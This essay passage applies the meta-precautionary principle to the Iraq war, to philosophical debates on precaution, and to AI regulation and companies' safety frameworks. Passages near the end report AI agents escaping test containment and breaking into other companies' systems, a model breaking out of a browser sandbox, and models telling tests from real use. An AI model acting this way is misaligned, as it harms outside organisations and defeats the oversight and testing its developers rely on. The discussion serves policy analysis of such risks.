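Raising the minimum probability helps the case for war only if the threat from Iraq was more probable than the dangers of invading. Suppose the threat had a 10 per cent chance and the dangers of invading had a 50 per cent chance. A minimum of 1 per cent would include both, but a minimum of 20 per cent would include only the dangers of invading. If the chances were reversed, the higher minimum would favour the invasion. A supporter of the war would therefore first have to show that the threat from Iraq was more probable.

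Steel's appeal to consistency does better. A version that required only weak evidence could not consistently recommend the war, given the intelligence warnings. A stricter version that required confirmed weapons could not recommend it either, because inspectors had found no stockpiles. This result does not depend on hindsight. Steel's efficiency requirement would also have favoured the inspections, which cost far less. Hans Blix, who led them, told the Security Council two weeks before the invasion that the remaining work would take months, not years. Supporters of the war could answer that Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and had readmitted them only because an army was gathering nearby.

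A supporter of the invasion could still get around the consistency requirement by redefining the harm. If only a nuclear attack on a Western city counts as harm, the war's likely effects, such as the deaths of many thousands of Iraqis, do not meet the harm condition, and the version of the principle that recommends the invasion becomes consistent. The obvious reply, that Iraqi lives count too, is a moral claim that neither consistency nor efficiency implies.

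### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. He claimed that nobody can follow it while also meeting other standards of rational choice, whereas Sunstein's objection is that it gives contradictory advice about different risks. Peterson divided outcomes into fatal and nonfatal ones and considered a rule that he thought every advocate of precaution would accept. Under this rule, a decision-maker should prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided that the difference in likelihood is large enough, the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely.

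His other standards were these:

- **Total order:** the decision-maker can rank all the options without going round in a circle.
- **Dominance:** she does not prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well in every possible case.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if a good nonfatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse nonfatal one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

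The contradiction comes mostly from the Archimedean condition. One design for a chemical plant might be less likely than another to make large profits but also less likely to explode. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the chance of an explosion, say from 3 per cent to 2, would make the two designs equally good. But if that reduction is large enough for the precautionary rule to apply, the rule implies that the safer design is better, so the two premises conflict. Peterson concluded that the precautionary rule was the premise to give up.

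In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem attacked three of the assumptions in the proof that the principle is incoherent. He first objected that the proof needs a complete list of possible outcomes, which people did not have for chlorofluorocarbons or mad cow disease. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintained that he could answer every objection. He replied to this one that the proof assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that likelihoods and outcomes can in principle be ranked, for example once more information arrives. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepted this for likelihoods but not for values, because more information may never tell us how to rank a ruined river against a ruined town.

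His objection to the Archimedean condition is stronger. The condition implies that some benefit can always make up for risking a bad outcome, but the point of a precautionary rule is that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can. Someone who accepts the rule rejects the condition, so she is not contradicting herself. Peterson conceded that the key intuition behind the condition is at odds with the precautionary principle.

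Rejecting the condition has a drawback. People accept slightly higher chances of death for small pleasures, for example by driving to a concert. A precautionary rule can allow this by ignoring small differences in risk, but Stefánsson proved that such rules can leave a government with no best choice.

Boyer-Kassem's last objection is that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear power plant is leaking, and a repair team can use either of two methods.

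| | Case 1 (30%) | Case 2 (20%) | Cases 3 to 7 (10% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | Leak repaired | Leak repaired | Team dies |
| Second method | Leak repaired | Team dies | Leak repaired |

The first method kills the team half the time and the second a fifth of the time, so any cautious person would choose the second. Peterson's rule recommends the first method because it compares a single 10 per cent case with the 20 per cent case. If the five 10 per cent cases are merged into one, the rule recommends the second method. Peterson called the merged description better, but Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson had given no reason, and that the five cases might be real alternatives, such as the explosion of five different devices. Bognar's method had the same weakness in the lake example.

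On balance, Boyer-Kassem has the stronger argument. He acknowledges that he has not proved that a coherent precautionary rule exists, but Peterson has not ruled one out, because he has proved only where such a rule differs from cost-benefit analysis. Peterson's argument does not apply to Steel's meta-precautionary principle in any case, since it targets a rule for choosing between acts. Peterson allowed that precaution might still guide beliefs or serve as a principle about decision rules.

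### Does it need a moral justification?

The principle excludes procedures that serious people defend, so it needs a justification for giving them up. Steel appeals to the historical record and avoids moral theory, which he thinks brings "controversial ethical theory baggage". Munthe replies that Steel's theory therefore "hangs in the air" as an account of what governments ought to do. The record alone cannot supply that justification, since calling a past delay a mistake already involves a moral judgment.

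Munthe also raises a problem of circularity. A critic might want firmer evidence that the principle would have prevented past harms before adopting it. Steel could object that the critic is treating uncertainty as a reason for inaction, but that objection assumes the principle the critic is questioning.

The same gap appears in Steel's treatment of future generations. He holds that their interests should count equally with ours, and argues for this by asking whether later generations would be willing to continue a policy that this one begins. Munthe points out that they might be willing to continue a policy that gave less weight to distant people, or might continue it only out of decency. Their willingness therefore does not show that everyone's interests count equally.

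Munthe extends this criticism to Steel's consistency requirement. Steel claims that it eliminates versions of the principle that ban everything, but Munthe thinks it only makes them useless, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. Munthe would combine Steel's account with his own ethics of risk.

The meta-precautionary principle needs less moral support than the specific versions of the precautionary principle do. People who want to maximize welfare and people who want to protect rights disagree about how much an uncertain harm should count, but neither has a reason to ignore it merely because scientists have no tested model of it. A stalled procedure does ignore it in practice. This argument is enough to exclude such procedures, but not to choose between arsenic limits of 10 and 5 parts per billion. Munthe's demand for a moral justification therefore still applies to Steel's full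 account, but only weakly to the meta-precautionary principle.

### Coarse laws and compounded caution

Jonathan Birch's proposal on animal sentience shows how coarse the laws Klein expects could be. Under it, good evidence of sentience in one species would bring its whole order under animal protection law. Good evidence of sentience in one crab species would thus protect some 15,000 species of crabs, shrimps and their relatives, very few of which scientists have studied. Klein does not expect the law to make every distinction, and would fill the gap with a comparison to the ethics of studying looted artefacts.

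His point is correct, but acting quickly requires some coarseness. A law that treated each species separately would need evidence about each one, and most species would wait indefinitely. Lawmakers can lessen the problem by starting with a broad category and allowing exceptions as evidence arrives, much as toxicologists relax an uncertainty factor when a manufacturer supplies a better study.

Neil Manson has the opposite worry, that scientists, governments and regulators who follow Steel will each make an allowance for the same possible harm from a new crop. Suppose a regulator thinks that missing a real hazard is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless crop. She should restrict the crop if the probability of harm is above 10 per cent. But if the scientists have applied the same weighting by choosing methods that multiply the odds of harm by nine, she will restrict crops whose probability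 of harm is above about 1.2 per cent. If the government also applies this weighting when it chooses the rule, the threshold falls to about 0.14 per cent, and few new crops would pass.

The meta-precautionary principle adds none of this weighting, since it sets no margin of safety. Manson's charge therefore still applies to Steel's account as a whole if nobody tracks who has already been cautious. Scientists could prevent most of the compounding by publishing their best estimate beside the cautious one, so that regulators can see how large a margin is already included.

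## Do calls to wait for clearer evidence of AI danger violate it?

Legislators deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) may not get firm evidence of harm until after the harm has occurred, a problem that asbestos and greenhouse gases also posed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that cause harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The report covers general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

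Rapid progress in AI makes the choice between false positives and false negatives harder. At the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of those tasks kept tripling each year, it would reach four and a half hours in the two years a bill might take to become law, and the evidence the bill's drafters relied on would describe much weaker systems.

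Further study may help less than hoped. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, partly because some models can tell a test from real use. Developers also keep much of what they know private. The report recommends no policy, and the dilemma by itself is no reason to wait. A government complies with the meta-precautionary principle if it weighs the two risks and then decides to wait, but not if it waits because its decision rule gives no answer without proof.

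No published work seems to apply Steel's principle to AI by name, so the conclusions below are an extension of it and not Steel's own.

### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large AI models, costing more than $100 million to train, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

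In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he also wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he would not settle for one that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a study of where the technology was heading.

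Only one of the message's two objections, the missing trajectory analysis, depends on uncertainty. If it had been Newsom's only reason, and he had done nothing more, his decision would have failed the five-step test for decision rules. His other objection was that the bill picked out models by their cost and computing power, so it would miss small specialised models that might be just as dangerous and would burden harmless uses of large ones. Better evidence of danger would not have answered that objection.

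Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom was working on the analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers, and that he promised to return to the matter with the legislature in its next session. The group published its findings in June 2025, and that September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This was evidence gathering rather than idle waiting, because researchers studied a specific question during the delay and a decision followed.

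The delay also left developers without binding duties for another year, and SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements that they be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, denied in a statement from the California State Senate that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and pointed out that the companies' voluntary commitments were "not enforceable". No catastrophe occurred during that year, but that is weak evidence that the delay was safe.

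### Other calls for better evidence

Newsom was one of many people who called for waiting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a critical survey of such calls, quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged him to reject the bill because there was "little scientific evidence of harm" on the scale of mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood "the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems", meaning the danger AI adds beyond what someone could already do with, for example, a search engine.

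Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors were more careful in 2024, writing that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". A cheap or reversible measure would presumably need less evidence. By July 2025 Bommasani and a similar group were also urging governments to help produce evidence faster by encouraging tests before release, making companies publish more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They favoured protocols that set out in advance how a government will respond to particular evidence.

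The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from records of similar drivers, but human extinction has no similar cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves only personal judgments, which differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

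| | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster's good record on other questions cannot show whether to trust their estimates of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1 per cent. By a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks can therefore go undetected.

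Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, through policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development and place the burden of evidence on those who want to limit people's freedom.

### Is the evidence lopsided?

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waits for the existing research to settle the matter will neglect some dangers systematically, because six biases shape that research:

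- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why.
- Some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate the group with worse things in subtler ways.
- Unprecedented disasters leave no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it.
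- Researchers come from a few countries and may miss problems elsewhere, such as caste in India.
- The field values performance. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more attention to how well systems work than to users' rights or ethics.
- Industry does and funds much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organizations by papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2023.

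Most of these biases make AI look safer than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor list others that make it look more dangerous: people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both sets of biases are plausible, and nobody has measured which has the larger effect. A government therefore has a reason to seek evidence from outside both groups, but not to assume that AI is more dangerous, or less, than it looks.

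Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of doubt. They print three passages without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which are about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who considered the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from Lofgren's letter.

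The two arguments do sound alike, but that proves little about AI. The doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General had found smoking harmful, so he was asking Congress to wait for evidence it largely had. In 2024 there was no comparable evidence of catastrophic harm from AI. An honest person facing real uncertainty will also use the same words as a lobbyist exaggerating it. Conflicts of interest are better grounds for suspicion. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and the founders of several AI firms, had undisclosed ties to companies. Those who repeated the argument in 2025 disclosed their interests.

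Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

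They set out 15 goals of this second kind. A government would found an institute to study AI risks and keep a register of the most advanced models. Developers would document each model's basic features and intended uses, their own risk assessments, assessments by independent outsiders, their plans to reduce risks, the model's effects after release, their security, their use of computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down. Officials would see these documents in full, the public would see an edited version, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The other goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and have incidents reported. By February 2025 the European Union had achieved nine of the 15 goals in full and five in part, while the United States had achieved only one in full, founding the institute.

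Requiring developers to document risks matters because lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing. An opposing lawyer could use the record in court. Without the requirement, a company that investigates risks carefully may be worse off than one that does not look.

Critics may object that the information would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if it did, the evidence would have persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. Their claim that the costs are practically negligible is less convincing. At a Washington panel in December 2026, the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers warned that differing state rules burden small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Limiting the duties to the largest developers would remove much of that cost.

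### Five claims

People who ask governments to wait make at least five different claims, often in the same letter. The table applies the five-step test to each.

| Claim | On today's evidence | If scientists confirmed it | Does uncertainty cause inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules before proven harm | No rules | Rules | Yes |
| Gather evidence first, with duties and dates | Reporting duties and a deadline | Further rules if the danger warrants them | No |
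| Set triggers now | A measure that is ready but not in force | The measure takes effect | Only if the trigger requires proof |
| The probabilities are too poor to use | Only measures that help at any level of risk | Costly measures too | Yes, for costly measures |
| Early rules do more harm than good | No rules | No rules | No |

The claim that there should be no rules before proven harm violates the principle. Lofgren's remark about the lack of evidence of mass casualties is an example if it stands on its own, because the only conclusive evidence of a first mass-casualty event is the event itself. Casado's question about marginal risk is a good one, since a rule should address the danger that AI adds. But if an agency may not act until researchers have measured that added danger, it cannot make any rule while the measurement is missing. An agency that used its best present estimate of the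 marginal risk would comply with the principle.

Gathering evidence first passes the test when somebody has a duty to produce the evidence and the government has a date by which to decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, supports such duties, asking policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. But the danger continues in the meantime, as it did for farm workers while a pesticide stayed on sale. This problem is greatest for steps that nobody can undo. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) once it has published them. Reporting duties alone are a poor response to that kind of release.

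Setting triggers now lets people who disagree about the danger agree on what to do if it appears. Whether a trigger complies with the principle depends on its wording. If a law restricts a model only once tests have shown that it helps novices make biological weapons, inconclusive tests leave the model unrestricted. If the law instead restricts any model whose developer cannot rule out such help, the same tests lead to restriction, much as toxicologists use a larger safety factor when data are missing. Several companies applied the stricter standard in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out such help.

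Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody can justify a particular probability of AI catastrophe, but a decision about a safety measure may not need one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm and a measure would cut its probability, *p*, by a tenth. The measure then prevents 1,000*p* units of expected harm. If it costs 1 unit, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.1 per cent, which is below the median estimates of both the AI experts and the forecasters in the tournament. If it costs 20 units, it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 2 per cent. The median AI expert's estimate would justify that measure, but the estimates of at least three-quarters of the forecasters would not.

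The policy of adopting only what helps "even if the risk is negligible" excludes both measures, unless they have other benefits worth their cost. The position as a whole passes the test, because it still lets a government act, for instance by strengthening its computer security. But it blocks every measure with a net cost, however small, for want of a well-founded probability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 10 per cent risk of extinction over a few decades would clearly make the issue a top priority, so the missing probability is what rules out costly measures. Steel's principle rejects the demand for such a probability before acting. They could answer that even the lowest estimates may be far too high. A government that believed this would still need a way to choose without probabilities, such as a version of the precautionary principle that asks for a plausible mechanism.

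**Early rules do more harm than good.** The principle allows this argument, which is about the harm regulation can do. Lofgren's letter made it too, warning about American competitiveness. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls for "light-touch" regulation that addresses the main concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation". There is also some evidence that early rules can be badly aimed. SB 1047 relied partly on the computing power used to train a model, and developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when they answer questions. A law with a fixed threshold could have missed models improved this way.

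People who use this argument have to meet the standard of evidence they set for others. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay fairly asked how they could know this if the risk is impossible to estimate. An official who demands proof of the danger but accepts a guess about a rule's side effects repeats the imbalance in the court ruling on asbestos.

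### Is the danger plausible enough?

A sceptic can reply that the principle does not apply, because there is too little evidence of a threat. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion. If catastrophic AI belongs in the same category, ignoring it does not violate the principle.

The harm would be serious, but the evidence varies by danger. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence for biological weapons is indirect. Models can supply expert laboratory instructions, but it is unclear how far a lack of materials and equipment would still stop an attacker. The evidence was weakest for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear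 way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, though they were improving in relevant areas.

The sceptic has a reasonable case on the further claim that AI could cause extinction. Unlike the mechanism behind climate change, the usual account of extinction by AI includes several stages that nobody has observed, such as systems greatly improving themselves and then resisting correction. People can reasonably disagree about whether this account describes a plausible mechanism or a series of conjectures.

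But the reply does not justify having no rules until harm is proven. A legislature that demands proof will usually demand it for cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as extinction, so its demand can still delay action. The sceptic also cannot require experts to agree that a danger is plausible before the principle applies. Experts often disagree because the evidence is incomplete, so this requirement would again make uncertainty an excuse for inaction.

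### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Until 2026 much of the evidence about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions came from laboratory experiments, and sceptics could doubt whether the behaviour would occur elsewhere. In July agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed that a setup error had left supposedly sealed tests connected to the internet and that copies of its Claude models had broken into real companies. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major escapes from containment by early September, but objected to the word "rogue" because it attributes human qualities to software and obscures other issues.

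These incidents weaken the claim that the danger is hypothetical. Agents attacked organizations that had nothing to do with the tests, so evidence of harm no longer depends on extrapolating from laboratory results. The incidents do not show that AI could permanently escape human control, let alone cause extinction.

Anthropic's case also shows how easily such behaviour can go unnoticed. According to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, the company found three break-ins only after searching 141,006 test runs. If that means three runs, and all runs were equally risky, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a tester who examined 1,000 runs would have had a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. The risk probably varied between runs, since the faulty setup mattered, but a small sample can mislead testers here as it does in studies of rats. The public knows about these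 break-ins because the company chose to search and publish, which supports the case for compulsory reporting.

*AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), a Korea Times editorial, attributes the incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can correct, and concludes that they "argue for prudence more than panic". It may well be right about the causes. But a danger that arises from ordinary mistakes is still a danger, and if known practices would prevent it, the case for requiring them is stronger. The editorial accepts much of this. It asks Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, so despite its title it belongs with the calls to gather evidence by requiring disclosure.

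Others think the incidents justify slowing down. An Irish Times columnist considers this rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain" (*‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI*, 2026). Like Read's argument about the climate, the columnist's argument depends on the possible loss being far greater than the possible gain. Supporters of AI dispute that by pointing to possible gains in medicine and science.

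### Who was waiting for evidence?

Some of the missing evidence arrived in 2026, which makes it possible to check roughly which politicians had been waiting for it. President Trump had not. In September the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and Hindustan Times reports that he called the industry's warnings a "hoax" and said that new rules would ruin American firms while China raced ahead. Someone who would refuse to regulate whatever the evidence showed complies with the principle, as does an agency that never restricts any product, so Trump's critics have to answer him on the facts and the costs.

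His argument about China concerns side effects, and its strength depends on the measure. A duty to report incidents would hardly slow a company down, but a halt to training might, and it could increase the danger if a less careful developer then took the lead. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke calls competition with China an unconvincing excuse for inaction, partly because Chinese systems have begun to behave in similar ways. She also notes that China published a new safety framework in September, which warns that AI's progress is accelerating itself. This weakens the claim that China would ignore the dangers, but the framework does not show what Chinese companies would do if American ones stopped.

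Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by early December. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that several earlier bills, including one on safeguards for high-risk systems, failed despite bipartisan support. They partly blame the Senate for discussing AI in private in 2023, which left the public with little understanding of the need to act. On their account, poor public information helped delay a law without anyone having to argue that the science was unsettled.

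The midterm elections in November gave the Democrats control of the Senate from January 2027. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, their leaders promise comprehensive legislation, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". The proposals differ widely in how much evidence they require before the government acts. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill that would halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, by contrast, rules out compulsory licences for new models.

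The House bill does not wait for proof of harm, so it avoids paralysis by uncertainty about AI's dangers. Its weakness is that the halt has no end date. If Congress never funded the staff, the halt would continue even if researchers found the systems safe. Steel's proportionality is the better test here. The bill's supporters would have to show that the evidence for the danger is stronger than the evidence that a long halt might do harm, and that a less burdensome measure would not protect people as well.

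Another proposal, the Frontier AI Act, would stop states from making some of their own rules for three years. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who wants companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The ban would apply however strong the evidence became, so under the five-step test uncertainty would not be the cause of a state's inaction. Whether the law as a whole could stall would depend on what it let federal officials do with new evidence during those three years.

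## Which AI safety procedures can uncertainty stall?

While Congress debated, AI companies mostly decided for themselves when a dangerous model needed extra protection. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Steel's principle applies first to whoever chooses the decision rule, so here it applies to companies as well as governments.

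Every AI safety framework needs a trigger, a condition that puts its safeguards into force. A framework, like a law, can require safeguards either once tests have shown a dangerous ability or unless tests have ruled one out. The two triggers lead to different results only when the tests are inconclusive.

### One ambiguous trial

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to know whether its model would help people with little training make a biological weapon. It asks 40 volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills, half using the model and half using only the internet. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, against five without it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 49. The developer has decided in advance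 that a rise of 10 points or more is dangerous.

| Plausible effect of the model | Safeguards once danger is shown | Safeguards unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A rise of 12 to 40 points | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Between a fall of 9 and a rise of 49 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Between a fall of 5 and a rise of 6 | No safeguards | No safeguards |

The middle row shows the trial's result. The best estimate, 20 points, is twice the danger level, but under the first trigger the model goes on sale without safeguards. If a larger trial confirmed that estimate, the same trigger would require safeguards. Only the lack of precision caused the inaction, so the first trigger fails the five-step test for decision rules, while the second passes.

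The developer could run the larger trial first. It would need about 170 volunteers in each group, more than eight times as many as in the smaller trial, to narrow the range to between 10 and 30 points, which would only just show the danger. Unless the developer held the model back, customers would be using it in the meantime.

### Safeguards without a finding

The clearest example of the second trigger is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which groups safeguards into levels. ASL-2 was the baseline for all the company's models, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

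To keep a much more capable new model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it was well below the Capability Threshold. Staff had to map the likely ways of misusing the model and produce strong evidence that it lacked the skills they required. They also had to test a version without safety training, which an attacker might remove, and forecast how far later improvements might raise the test results. If they could not make this case, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company warned in a footnote that it might treat models this way for a substantial period even if they were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

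In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safety standard without having determined that the model required it. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the important tests, and Anthropic reported that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard.

The safeguards were fairly narrow. Automatic filters blocked extended help with weapons, but did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Like a provisional limit on a chemical, the protections were open to revision. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold, and its policy required it to review them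 at least once a year.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) quotes a staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without extensive safeguards. These included refusing dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason a few weeks later.

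*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, praised the rating as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. The praise is deserved, but OpenAI said it had "chosen" the rating, so it could choose to be less cautious with its next model. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stronger on this point because it set out in advance what would follow from an inconclusive result.

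### The 25 days before Astra's rating

OpenAI's framework has a higher rating, "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out this rating for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored it for risky actions during training and testing, and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also expand testing before any release.

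On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had confirmed Astra met the Critical threshold. In one expert-led assessment, the model broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. A company that waited for this finding would have kept Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days while its own staff used and trained it. One case cannot show how often such suspicions prove correct, and nobody has confirmed the earlier suspicion about Claude Opus 4.

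It is less clear how strictly OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. In August it paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls. This fits the framework if those controls were the safeguards it still had to specify. If they were not, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason for a milder response than "reached". A milder response to weaker evidence can be sensible, since a complete halt is more disruptive than extra monitoring, but OpenAI should set that out in its framework in advance. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the document on 18 August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

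### When the measure runs out

Both triggers depend on tests, and a test stops being informative when models become too good at it. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model can handle the hardest question, but not how much more it can do. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

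METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, has the same problem on a larger scale. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

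A long horizon is hard to estimate because the estimate has to come from the few longest tasks. If a set contains only five tasks of about 40 hours and a model completes three, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. Its horizon could therefore be below 40 hours or far above.

Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. If the safeguards apply only once someone shows that the horizon exceeds 40 hours, they will not take effect until somebody builds a better set of tasks. Having three experts attempt each of 100 forty-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work, and newer models might outgrow those tasks too. If the safeguards apply unless someone can show that the horizon is below 40 hours, they take effect at once.

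The second trigger prevents paralysis, but it also stops distinguishing dangerous models from others. It would restrict every later model that performed as well on the existing tasks, whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

A limit on what a test can measure matters much less if the threshold is well below it. A reading of "at least 16 hours" is enough to show that a model has passed a threshold of 10 hours. Anthropic's 2025 policy used an early checkpoint of this kind for the risk that AI would speed up AI research. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company would consider the higher thresholds ruled out. This avoided a lot of difficult testing while models were weak. Once models could do such tasks, Anthropic needed another way to rule out the thresholds.

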